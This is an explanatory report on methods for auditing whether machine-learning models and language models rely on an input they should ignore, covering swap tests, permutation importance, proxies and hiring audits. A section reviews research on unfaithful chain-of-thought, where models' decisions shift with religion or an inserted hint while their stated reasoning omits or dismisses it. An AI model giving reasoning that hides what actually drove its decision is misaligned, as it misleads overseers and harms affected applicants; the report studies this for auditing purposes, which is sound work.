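# Auditing whether a trained model relies on an input it was supposed to ignore

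## What it can mean for a model to rely on an input

A machine-learning model is a function that turns inputs into an output, using settings that a computer has tuned on past examples. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals to flag chest X-rays that may show pneumonia, and courts in the United States to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Often the model is supposed to ignore one piece of information, such as an applicant's race, a mark that identifies the hospital behind a scan, or a hint in a language model's prompt. This report calls that information the forbidden input, or A. An audit for reliance is an attempt to find out, after training, whether the model uses A anyway.

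Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, examined COMPAS, a commercial score of reoffending risk whose workings are secret, because of the concern that such scores draw on race or sex, or on proxies for them. But a score can draw on an input in several senses. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, compare the definitions of an irrelevant input that statisticians and computer scientists use, and decline to pick a correct one. A forecaster may call an input irrelevant if leaving it out does not reduce accuracy, while a scientist may require that the output never change with it. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye treat these as different questions, rather than treating one as a poor estimate of the other.

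### Basic terms

We write f for the model and x for the inputs in one case, so f(x) is the output, such as a score between 0 and 1. A loss measures how far an output is from the true outcome y. A common choice is the squared error, (y − f(x))². The expected loss is the average loss over the whole population of cases. Training adjusts the settings inside f until the average loss on a set of examples is low. Developers usually keep some examples out of training and use these held-out data to check how well the model does on new cases.

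A good result on held-out data does not show how the model produced it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The held-out pictures had the same arrangement, and the network did well on them. On new pictures that broke the link between position and shape, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned position. A rule based on shape would also have passed the original test, as would one that counted white pixels, because the moons were smaller.

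Two quantities are independent if the value of one carries no information about the value of the other. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Independent quantities have zero correlation, and for two yes-or-no quantities, zero correlation also implies independence. Both concepts describe quantities as they are observed, whereas an intervention sets a quantity to a chosen value. In *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)*, König, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021) distinguish a variable in the world from the matching entry in the model's input, and audits need that distinction. For example, overwriting the postcode on an application form intervenes on the entry, while moving the applicant to another district intervenes on the variable and may also change her job and rent.

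### How a forbidden input gets in

Ordinary training does not distinguish forbidden inputs from permitted ones. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a feature of the input useful if it correlates with the correct label, and note that loss minimisation selects features only by usefulness. It does not favour an animal's ears or tail over an imperceptible pattern that predicts the label equally well. So if A helps to predict the outcome beyond what the other inputs supply, using A lowers the loss, and training will tend to produce a model that uses it. Data in which A adds nothing to the prediction can prevent this, as can a different objective. For example, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, added to the loss a penalty on the squared gap between two groups' average predictions.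 They also reversed the sign of the penalty to reward the gap, which gave them models with deliberately unequal predictions to audit.

A neural network's reliance on a feature can depend on how easily the network can extract it, as well as on how much it lowers the error. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) used artificial datasets with two features, and varied both how well each feature predicted the label and how easily a network could extract it. Networks could over-rely on the easier feature at the expense of the more predictive one. Reliance may also depend on the stage of training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that a network trained on coloured digits learns the colour shortcut rapidly at the start, and that the digit itself becomes dominant only later. Fisher and colleagues stress that many models can fit the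 same data almost equally well while depending on entirely different inputs, so an auditor who knows the data and the accuracy still has to examine the particular model.

The problem comes in three forms. In the simplest, A is one of the model's inputs. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson et al., 2017) gives the example of a retailer that takes pregnancy status from its pharmacy's prescription records and uses it to market baby products.

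A model can also rely on A after the developer has deleted it, by recovering it from the remaining inputs. The same retailer could infer from a customer's shopping history that she is pregnant. A permitted input, or a combination of them, that predicts the forbidden one is called a proxy. Because proxies may remain, deleting A is only weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on it.

A may also be a cue inside a text or an image, which cannot be removed by deleting a column. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Some cues are invisible to people. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*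 (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) recounts that networks can recognise a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, although expert radiologists apparently cannot, or at least are not trained to.

### Five senses of reliance

In the most literal sense, a model relies on A if its output changes when A changes and every other input stays fixed. Raskutti and colleagues call an input functionally irrelevant if some function g of the other inputs alone gives the same output as f for every possible x. A single exception therefore counts as reliance, even if it is rare or matches nobody who has ever applied for a loan. They also define a local version, in which the output is insensitive to the input in the neighbourhood of one case, so a model can be insensitive to A around one applicant and sensitive to it around another.

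Reliance can also mean that the model's accuracy depends on A. Fisher and colleagues measure this by replacing each case's value of A with the value from another case chosen at random, which keeps the overall mix of values but makes them useless for prediction. They then divide the expected loss after the replacement by the expected loss before it. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that the loss has doubled. This ratio describes one fixed model. It is easily confused with a quantity defined by Raskutti and colleagues, which is the difference between the lowest loss that any model of a given type can reach with the input and the lowest it can reach without it. That difference can be zero even when the model in use depends heavily on A, since some other model might do equally well from the remaining inputs.

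Relying on an input can also mean that the input accounts for a share of a prediction. An attribution method assigns each input a part of one output, so an auditor could say that A accounted for a certain number of points in a rejected applicant's score. These numbers depend on how the method handles inputs it treats as missing. In the interventional version, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the analyst sets an input to a baseline value and records how the prediction changes. In the conditional version, the analyst calculates how the expected prediction changes once they know the input's value, so the attribution also reflects whatever tends to accompany that input. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on the application.

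König and colleagues illustrate the same distinction, for accuracy over a whole population, with a model that uses zip code and job experience, where ethnicity is associated with zip code. Ethnicity has zero direct importance but nonzero associative importance, because information about it reaches the prediction through zip code.

A fourth sense concerns the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of a neural network passes on. A is encoded if an auditor can read it off those activations, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained for the purpose. This is reliance only in a loose sense. Glocker and colleagues describe a classifier that sorts objects by colour, from internal features that would also allow someone to sort them by shape, although shape has no bearing on the colour decision. The network's final step can use information only if it is present in the layer before,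 but its presence there does not prove that the final step uses it. Datta and colleagues similarly think a prohibition should require systems to "simulate ignorance" of protected information, so a system that has inferred the information still complies if the inference does not affect its decisions.

In the last sense, a model relies on A if its outputs, taken over the population, tend to be higher or lower for one group than for the other. Independence of the outputs from A is called demographic parity. *Theoretical Guarantees for Model Auditing with Finite Adversaries* (Diaz, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) uses "rely on" for this statistical dependence, even when the predictor does not take the protected variable as an input. On the literal reading, such a predictor cannot rely on A, because its input contains no value of A to change. Comparisons of error rates between groups also belong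 to this last sense, though they may give different results from comparisons of outputs.

Some of these senses are logically related. If no change to A ever alters the output, then giving A a random value cannot alter the loss, so the model does not rely on A in the accuracy sense either. The converse fails, because the loss can stay the same even when changes to A alter the output. Neither an unchanged output nor an unchanged loss rules out a difference in outcomes. Because of such gaps, Raskutti and colleagues advise analysts not to substitute one method for another, or rank methods, unless the methods target the same notion of irrelevance.

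### What an auditor can see

An auditor's access determines which of these senses she can test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, she can submit inputs of her own design, called queries, and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer or part of the activations. White-box access gives her the whole model, including its weights, the settings that training adjusted. Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

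Comparing outcomes requires the least access, since an auditor needs only a record of the model's outputs and each person's value of A. Changing A and observing the output requires querying the model, and measuring the effect on accuracy also requires the true outcomes. Some attribution methods need only queries. Others need gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input, which ordinarily require access to the model's internals, and a probe needs the model's activations.

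Training data cannot replace access to the model. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, observe that the same data can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on the rest of the training process. They therefore treat the ability to query the finished model as the minimum for a meaningful audit. Casper and colleagues think queries miss too much, partly because there are too many possible inputs to test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access to the most advanced AI systems as often limited to queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. A company's internal teams, by contrast, may see the whole model and its training process, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes.

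The auditor also needs data that records A, and a company that may not use race may never have collected it. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) suggests that the auditor may then have to infer A, and defends doing so because the purpose is to discover misuse. Too little data can limit an audit more than too little access. Goyal and colleagues trained networks to audit 1,650 small classifiers, and varied the number of queries, the size of the auditing network and the depth of access. Queries and size mattered more than access to the internals for estimating the gap in average predictions between two groups. Access to the internals mattered more for catching a developer who had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The classifiers had only a handful of inputs each, so the results could well differ for a large model.

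### A worked example

A lender scores loan applicants, each of whom has four characteristics coded 0 or 1. A is the forbidden input. I is income, with 1 for high. S is the application channel, say 0 for a branch and 1 for the website. A, I and S are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. P is the postcode area, which matches A in 90% of cases whatever the values of A, I and S. The correlation between P and A is therefore 0.8. Repayment depends only on income, so among applicants with the same income, A, P and S don't help predict who will repay.

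Three models are on offer.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Direct | 0.3 + 0.4I + 0.2A |
| Proxy | 0.3 + 0.4I + 0.2P |
| Combination | 0.3 + 0.4I, plus 0.2 if A and S differ |

The formulas are assumed for this example. Training on a large sample of these applicants would give no lasting reason to include A, P or S, since none of them improves on predictions made from income alone. Such models could arise if the lender had trained them on older records, in which A was associated with repayment, or on the past decisions of loan officers who favoured one group.

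All three models give scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each to a quarter of the applicants. They differ in which applicants receive the extra 0.2, so someone who saw only the list of scores could not tell the models apart.

A reader of the formulas would probably say immediately that the direct model relies on A, even though its A term does nothing to predict repayment. The proxy model never receives A, but it receives a digit that matches A nine times in ten. The combination model receives A but attaches no fixed reward or penalty to it. Instead, it contains an interaction, which means that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Applicants with A = 1 get an extra 0.2 only if they apply at the branch, and applicants with A = 0 get it only if they apply on the website.

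## Swapping the input and comparing the outputs

The most direct way to find out whether one of the lender's models uses A is to submit the same application twice, once with A = 0 and once with A = 1, and compare the scores. This swap test checks for reliance in the literal sense. We write f(x, a) for the model's output when A has the value a and the other inputs have the values x. The model is insensitive to A if f(x, a) = f(x, a′) for every x and any two values a and a′.

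Computer security researchers call this condition noninterference. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982 for computers that handle secrets. Nothing a user with high clearance types may change what a user with low clearance sees. In *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Teuber and Beckert apply the idea to loan decisions by treating the applicant's group, A, as the secret and the decision as the public output. Their definition allows a program to read A as long as A never influences the decision.

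*A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) proved that noninterference fails exactly when the secret input has a causal effect on the visible output while the other inputs stay fixed. A swap test is therefore a controlled experiment on the model. The auditor sets every entry on the form herself, so she doesn't need a theory of how race relates to income or address in the world.

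### Four summaries of a swap

Each swap yields a difference, d(x) = f(x, 1) − f(x, 0), which auditors summarise in several ways. The maximum change is the largest absolute value of d(x) over all possible x, and it is zero exactly when the model is insensitive to A. The average absolute change is the mean of |d(x)| over the population of cases. The average signed change is the mean of d(x) itself, so increases and decreases cancel. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the swap changes the decision, and it depends on the cutoff that turns scores into decisions.

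| Model | Maximum change | Average absolute change | Average signed change | Flip rate, cutoff 0.6 | Flip rate, cutoff 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| Proxy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combination | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The proxy model does not take A as an input, and the auditor leaves the postcode unchanged, so the output stays the same. To detect the proxy, she would have to change the postcode too, as discussed in the section on proxies. She can also miss a model's reliance on A if the form records A in two fields and she changes only one.

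In the combination model, changing A from 0 to 1 raises the score of every branch applicant by 0.2 and lowers the score of every website applicant by 0.2. Half the applicants use each channel, so the average signed change is zero even though every score changes. Teuber and Beckert describe a program with the same structure, which approves an applicant if a group code and a second, independent code match. Each code is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so the program approves half of each group, but swapping the group code always reverses the decision.

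The cutoff matters because the swap moves scores only between 0.3 and 0.5, or between 0.7 and 0.9. A lender who approves everyone above 0.6 would see no flips from any of the three models. If the lender later raised the cutoff to 0.8, half the decisions of the direct and combination models would depend on A, even though neither model had changed.

The choice of summary also affects how we read real audits. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen large language models (LLMs) as screeners of job applicants. For each of 6,006 real job postings, they built four pairs of fictitious candidates. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone screen. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from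 2023, answered "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often for White-sounding names. GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, answered "yes" 0.14 points more often for Black-sounding names, a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

The order reverses when the models are ranked by flip rate. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 of the 24,024 pairs (7.4%), compared with 1,396 (5.8%) for GPT-3.5-turbo. The older model answered "yes" to 91% of candidates, so fewer of its pairs could have flipped. The newer model's flips were split almost evenly, with 871 favouring the White-sounding name and 904 favouring the Black-sounding one. McNemar's test, the significance test that Gao and colleagues use, compares only these two counts, so it cannot detect reliance whose effects cancel out, as in the combination model.

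Still, 7.4% doesn't measure reliance on race, because two White-sounding names might also get different answers. Gao and colleagues report no such comparison, and a swap audit of names needs one before the auditor can attribute the flips to race.

### What "no change found" proves

Suppose the auditor draws n applications at random, swaps A in each, and sees no flips. If the true flip rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. If the flip rate were above 3/n, the auditor would see no flips less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

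With 1,000 pairs, the bound is 0.3%. Among a million applicants, up to 3,000 decisions could still depend on A. The bound also applies only to the population she sampled, and it does not limit how much any one output can change. If a model uses A for only one applicant in 100,000, 1,000 random pairs have about a 1% chance of including such an applicant.

For a very small model, she can test every combination of inputs instead of sampling. The lender's form has three yes-or-no entries besides A, which makes eight combinations. Trying both values of A with each one takes sixteen queries and shows whether A ever changes the output. With forty such entries, there would be about 1.1 trillion combinations, too many to test this way.

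In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) count the queries an auditor needs. They call a pair of inputs responsive if the two differ only in the feature under audit and get different predictions. Their auditor must never flag a model that is insensitive to the feature, and must flag a model with probability at least 1 − δ if more than a fraction ε of pairs are responsive. Testing on the order of (1/ε) log(1/δ) random pairs meets both requirements for any model. Setting δ to 5% gives the 3/n rule.

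The auditor can do better if she knows what type of model she is auditing and the developer explains each answer. Suppose the model is a linear classifier, which adds up its inputs with fixed weights and compares the total with a cutoff, and each explanation is the nearest input that would have received the other answer. The shortest route to the boundary is perpendicular to it, so the difference between the two inputs is proportional to the weights. The weight on A is therefore zero if A has the same value in both inputs and nonzero otherwise, so the auditor needs only one query.

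Other explanations, such as anchors, help less. An anchor is a region around the input in which the model gives the same answer. In the worst case, an auditor with anchors needs about as many queries as it takes to learn the whole linear model without them, and that number grows in proportion to the number of input features. On a dataset of adult incomes, more typical anchors cut the number of queries by over half.

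A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of tests on single inputs, and the explanation is the path of tests. The worst-case number of queries grows with the number of nodes, but the averages were far lower. Yadav and colleagues needed an average of 54 queries with explanations and 905 with random testing on a credit-default tree with 1,030 nodes. On a smaller tree for adult income, the averages were 11 and 248. Their procedure stops as soon as A appears on a path, which is slightly weaker evidence than a flipped prediction because a tree can branch on A and give the same prediction on both sides.

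These savings assume an honest developer. If the developer answers from a different model, the auditor cannot tell from the answers. To prevent this, Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the model to a trusted third party. If the answers are truthful but the explanations might be false, checking anchors can take more queries than testing random pairs.

An auditor with the source code can sometimes replace sampling with a proof. Teuber and Beckert consider three small loan programs, one that decides by group, one by credit score, and one by both. They describe how KeY, a theorem prover for software, can establish that the credit-score program satisfies noninterference, meaning that changing an applicant's group never changes the decision. Such a proof covers every possible input, including combinations that no applicant has ever had.

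The third program demands a higher credit score from applicants near retirement. This violates noninterference, but the auditor can still prove the weaker property that age makes no difference outside a stated band of scores and ages. People can then argue about whether that exception is justified. This kind of analysis needs the code and a finite set of inputs. Auditors of large language models often have neither the code nor a manageable set of inputs, so they have to sample.

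Some systems also change between queries. Tschantz and colleagues studied how websites use visitors' data to choose advertisements, a setting where the auditor cannot reset the system before the second query. They proved that no black-box analysis of such a system can establish with certainty that it uses A or that it doesn't. The system might have produced the same sequence of outputs whatever the auditor entered, and a system that looked insensitive might have reacted to an input she didn't try. They propose that the auditor instead assign values of A at random to many profiles and test whether the groups differ consistently.

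In an earlier study that they review, Guha and colleagues posed as the same visitor twice and as a changed visitor once. They used the difference in advertisements between the two identical visits as the background rate of change, and counted only a larger difference as a response to the changed visitor. A frozen model that always returns the same output for the same input doesn't need this control, because a single changed output proves that it is sensitive to the edit. A language model may need it even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because providers' systems don't always return identical results.

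### Swaps in text and images

When the input is a column coded 0 or 1, the auditor can simply switch the value, but a sentence or a photograph usually has no obvious swap. For example, most résumés don't state the applicant's race, so auditors change the name instead. A name may also suggest social class, age or whether someone was born abroad, and any of these could cause the change in output.

Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names carefully for *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, the 2004 experiment on which most name audits draw. They started with names that were much more common among one racial group in Massachusetts birth records. They then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name and dropped those that people did not reliably associate with the expected race, such as Maurice and Jerome. To check for class, they compared employers' response to each first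 name with the education of mothers who had given it to their children, and found little relationship. This is evidence about employers in 2001 and 2002, and doesn't establish how a language model reads the same names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, concede that their audit of language models cannot separate race from class.

The size of an effect can also depend on how the auditor makes the edit. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to propose and write the edits. For gender, some versions changed the pronouns, some changed a first name from "Neil" to "Neila", and some added a phrase such as "male Director". In hiring decisions by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the advantage for women ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points across the four versions that passed the paper's filters. The four versions are probably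 best treated as swaps of four different inputs, each carrying information about gender.

Edits can also make an input unusual. Arcuschin and colleagues' generator sometimes produced unlikely combinations, such as an applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, and a model might react to the oddity rather than the religion. They used a second language model to discard edits that changed more than intended, but some odd cases remained.

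Editing images causes a similar problem. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a pneumonia detector uses the metal token on a chest X-ray to identify the hospital. If she paints over the token, she also creates a smooth patch that no real scan contains. She can paint the same patch elsewhere on the scan and compare the two effects. Networks can also recognise a patient's race from X-rays, but radiologists apparently cannot, so an auditor testing for race wouldn't know which pixels to change or be able to check the result by eye.

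### From résumés to language models

Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. They usually sent two stronger and two weaker résumés per advertisement, and in each pair they gave one a White-sounding name and the other an African-American-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of the others, a gap of 3.2 percentage points, which was about as large as the effect of eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with African-American-sounding names.

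Bertrand and Mullainathan never sent an employer the same résumé under both names in this experiment. They used random assignment to make the two groups of résumés comparable, so they could estimate an average effect but not what a particular employer would have done if the name had been swapped. At the level of advertisements, 8.4% of employers favoured the White-sounding names and 3.5% favoured the African-American-sounding ones. With a model, an auditor can submit the same résumé twice and change only the name.

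Latanya Sweeney had applied the idea to software by 2013. Tschantz and colleagues recount that searches for characteristically Black names brought up more advertisements containing the word "arrested" than searches for characteristically White names. Later audits of language models produced conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews one that used 42 prompt templates and found that Black women received the least advantageous advice, and another that used 750,000 prompts about hiring and salaries and found that models favoured White female-sounding names.

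Gao and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to the age of the models. In their audit, seven of the thirteen models released from 2024 onwards favoured Black-sounding names by margins that remained significant after correction for testing many models. The largest margin was 3.01 points. None of the thirteen significantly favoured White-sounding names. They suggest that later training meant to make models behave well first reversed the bias and then reduced it. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from before 2024 and did not compare versions of a model with and without that training.

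Vohra and Ravikiran examined the form of the question instead. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models had favoured minority applicants when rating aid requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. To see whether this pattern held in other settings, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 queries to five current models. They took twelve applications each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and attached names that signal race and gender. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates.

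None of the audit's 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after statistical correction. Applications with Black-sounding names scored about 0.05 points higher on the five-point scale, roughly half the effect in the earlier benchmark. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +0.2. The audit measured group averages, so individual decisions that flipped in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

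They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to test what their method could detect. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 ranking positions as 0.48. They measured a planted gap of 0.10, about the size of the disparities in dispute, as 0.08, with an interval that included zero. For hiring, a larger sample let them rule out a ranking penalty of the size the earlier benchmark had reported, but they could not do so for lending or triage.

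Two of their other results are relevant to designing a swap. In one part of the study, a change of wording seemed to open a gap of 0.32 points between groups, but the two groups had been attached to different applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01. The order of the candidates also mattered. The first-listed candidate gained 0.11 positions, an effect about as large as, or larger than, any they measured for race.

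When the four applications in a ranking were identical except for the name, the models ranked all four equally every time. But they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they usually described both kinds of request as tests of fairness or bias. These ties are therefore weak evidence that a model would ignore names in a real shortlist, where candidates differ. For this reason, Vohra and Ravikiran based their ranking results on sets of candidates with different qualifications, which the models called fairness tests without being asked only 2% of the time. The results of other audits have also changed under more realistic prompts, and this report discusses those audits alongside the methods for looking inside a model.

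### Does the stated reasoning mention the input?

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Swap tests provide a way to check whether an auditor can tell from this text if A played a part.

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for inputs that change a model's decisions but that the model doesn't cite as a reason. They tested seven models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions. For each candidate input, they made one version of the application that contained or emphasised it and one that did not. They then examined the model's reasoning in the pairs where the decision flipped. In one example, adding a sentence about religious affiliation to 2,500 loan applications led Claude Sonnet 4 to approve applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the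 decision flipped. In one of these pairs, it called the applicant's debts too high in one response and acceptable given his creditworthiness in the other.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted an input as unmentioned if it appeared as a reason in at most 30% of the flipped cases, so the model may still have disclosed an "unmentioned" input in some of those cases. About a third of the effects they report have 95% confidence intervals that include zero.

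A simpler experiment inserts a hint that the model should ignore. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) puts a sentence of the form "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" before a multiple-choice question, where X differs from the model's original answer. If the model switches to X, a second language model judges whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Here A is the presence of the hint, and the switch is a flip. Because the experiment scores only switches, it leaves out cases where a hint reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway.

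According to *Thought Branches* (2025), a hint can shift a model's answers even if the reasoning never mentions it. The hint might lead the model into an obviously bad argument, or it might slightly bias many steps that each look reasonable. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions with no hint inserted. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful on these questions, but not perfectly so.

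Studies disagree about what counts as an admission. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning "can be faithful without hint verbalization". In *Lie to Me* (2026), a response passes only if its reasoning depends on the hint, so a response that mentions the hint and dismisses it fails. Arcuschin and colleagues count a dismissal as a mention, such as a statement that religion was "not a factor". A model that dismissed A in its reasoning and used it anyway could therefore do well in one study and badly in another. Neither scoring rule affects the evidence from the swap, which depends only on the answers.

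### Changing the person instead of the entry

A swap test holds the other inputs fixed even if A influences them in the world. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, lets them change with A. It requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each characteristic depends on others and on unobserved background factors. As Teuber and Beckert define it, one takes an actual person, infers what one can about their background factors, sets A to the other value and recalculates everything that A influences. The decision model is counterfactually fair if the probability of each decision stays the same.

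This can reverse the conclusion about the proxy model. In the worked example, the postcode area P matches A for 90% of applicants. Suppose A determines the postcode area of 80% of applicants, and a coin toss determines it for the other 20%. Half of that 20% will match A by chance, which gives the 90%. Changing A would then change the postcode area of 80% of applicants and move the proxy model's score by 0.2 for each of them. The average absolute change across all applicants would be 0.16, whereas the swap test gives zero.

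But the same data could have arisen differently. A and the postcode might both reflect where an applicant's grandparents lived, with A having no influence on the postcode. Changing A would then leave the postcode unchanged, and the proxy model would pass. If the auditor sees only how often A and P match, no number of applications can show which explanation is right. A swap test avoids this difficulty but misses any information about A that reaches the model through P.

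The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raises a more basic objection: race cannot be switched on its own. On her view, race consists partly of social relations that shape a person's schooling, neighbourhood and work history and affect what these mean to others, so it is not a separate trait. She argues that an applicant therefore cannot stay the same while only her race changes, and that describing an experiment as such a comparison misrepresents what discrimination is. The objection seems to apply at least as strongly to counterfactual fairness, because its causal model has to represent race as a separate variable that affects the others.

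The natural reply is that a swap test changes an entry on a form rather than a person's race. The auditor overwrites the entry and observes what the model does, and this operation is well defined whatever race turns out to be. Bertrand and Mullainathan make a similar point in a footnote, saying that, strictly, their effects concern how racially distinctive a name sounds. If the rule forbids the lender's model from using the entry A, a single changed score proves a violation.

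I find this reply convincing for an entry coded 0 or 1, but it limits what the auditor can claim. She has shown that the model responds to the entry, and would need a further argument to call the result racial discrimination. The reply works less well for names. In that case the forbidden input is the applicant's race but the auditor changes a name, so she still has to decide which pairs of names differ in race and in nothing else that matters.

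## Scrambling the input and measuring the loss of accuracy

Permutation importance tests for reliance in the accuracy sense. The auditor shuffles one input's values among the cases and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. This requires knowing what later happened to the applicants, whereas a swap test only compares two outputs.

Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 past applicants and knows who repaid. The auditor first calculates the model's average loss on these records. She then shuffles the column of A values and leaves every other column, including repayment, unchanged. She runs the model on the altered records, without retraining it, and calculates the loss again.

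Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, write Breiman's measure for input j as

VIⱼ = Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with input j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))],

where L is the loss and the sum runs over all cases. For random forests, Breiman calculated the loss on each case using only the trees that had not seen that case in training, so that memorised cases would not distort the result.

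The result of a single shuffle depends partly on chance. Fisher and colleagues instead combine each applicant's record with the A value of every other applicant and average the loss over all the pairs, which makes 999,000 pairs for 1,000 applicants. If that is too slow, the auditor can split the records into two halves and swap the A values between them. Dividing the resulting loss by the loss on the original records gives a ratio that Fisher and colleagues call model reliance, where 1 means no reliance.

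### Usefulness and influence

Model reliance depends on the data as well as on the model. The table shows model reliance for the lender's direct model, 0.3 + 0.4I + 0.2A, under three assumptions about who repays.

| True probability of repayment | Ordinary loss | Loss with A shuffled | Model reliance on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 + 0.4I | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 0.3 + 0.4I + 0.2A | 0.19 | 0.21 | 1.11 |
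| 0.5 + 0.4I − 0.2A | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.91 |

The expected squared loss for an applicant who repays with probability p is p(1 − p), which comes from the unpredictability of repayment itself, plus the squared distance between the score and p. In the middle row, p is 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, each for a quarter of the applicants, so p(1 − p) averages 0.19. The scores equal these probabilities, so the squared distance is zero before shuffling. Shuffling gives half the applicants the wrong value of A and moves their scores by 0.2. This adds 0.2² = 0.04 to their expected loss, or 0.02 averaged over all applicants, so the average loss rises from 0.19 to 0.21, a ratio of about 1.11.

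In the top row, as in the original example, repayment depends only on income. Every score is 0.1 away from the true probability both before and after the shuffle, so the ratio is exactly 1. Yet the model is the same in all three rows, and changing A always moves the score by 0.2.

In the bottom row, the model uses A in the wrong direction. It raises the scores of applicants with A = 1, who are less likely to repay, so scrambling A improves its predictions. Fisher and colleagues note that a ratio below 1 is possible but usually means the model is suboptimal. An auditor who looked only for ratios above 1 would clear the lender in the top and bottom rows. These are arguably the worse violations, since the lender can't defend them by saying that A helped it predict repayment.

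The combination model has a ratio of 1 in all three rows. Its ratio would reach 1.11 only if repayment followed the same combination of A and application channel as the score.

The remedy is to shuffle A in the same way but measure the change in predictions, regardless of whether the loss changes. Fisher and colleagues attribute this approach to a 2016 paper by Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) discusses an index of this kind, equal to half the average squared change in the prediction. For both the direct and the combination model, half the scores move by 0.2, so the average squared change is 0.02 and the index is 0.01, regardless of who repays. The index is zero for the proxy model, as in the swap test. Squared changes cannot cancel out, so the index is zero only if the output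 doesn't depend on A, at least for the combinations of inputs that shuffling can produce.

This is close to a swap test in which half the applicants happen to get their own value back. It doesn't require knowing outcomes, which helps lenders because they never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

The two measurements agree if the model's scores are the true probabilities. The rise in squared loss then equals the average squared change in the scores, as in the middle row, where both are 0.02. Borgonovo and colleagues prove a version of this for models that predict perfectly. So the rise in loss is a fair measure of influence for a very good model, but may be a poor one for a model that makes systematic errors about A. The rise in loss is the better measure of how much of a model's reported accuracy came from A, as with the pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals.

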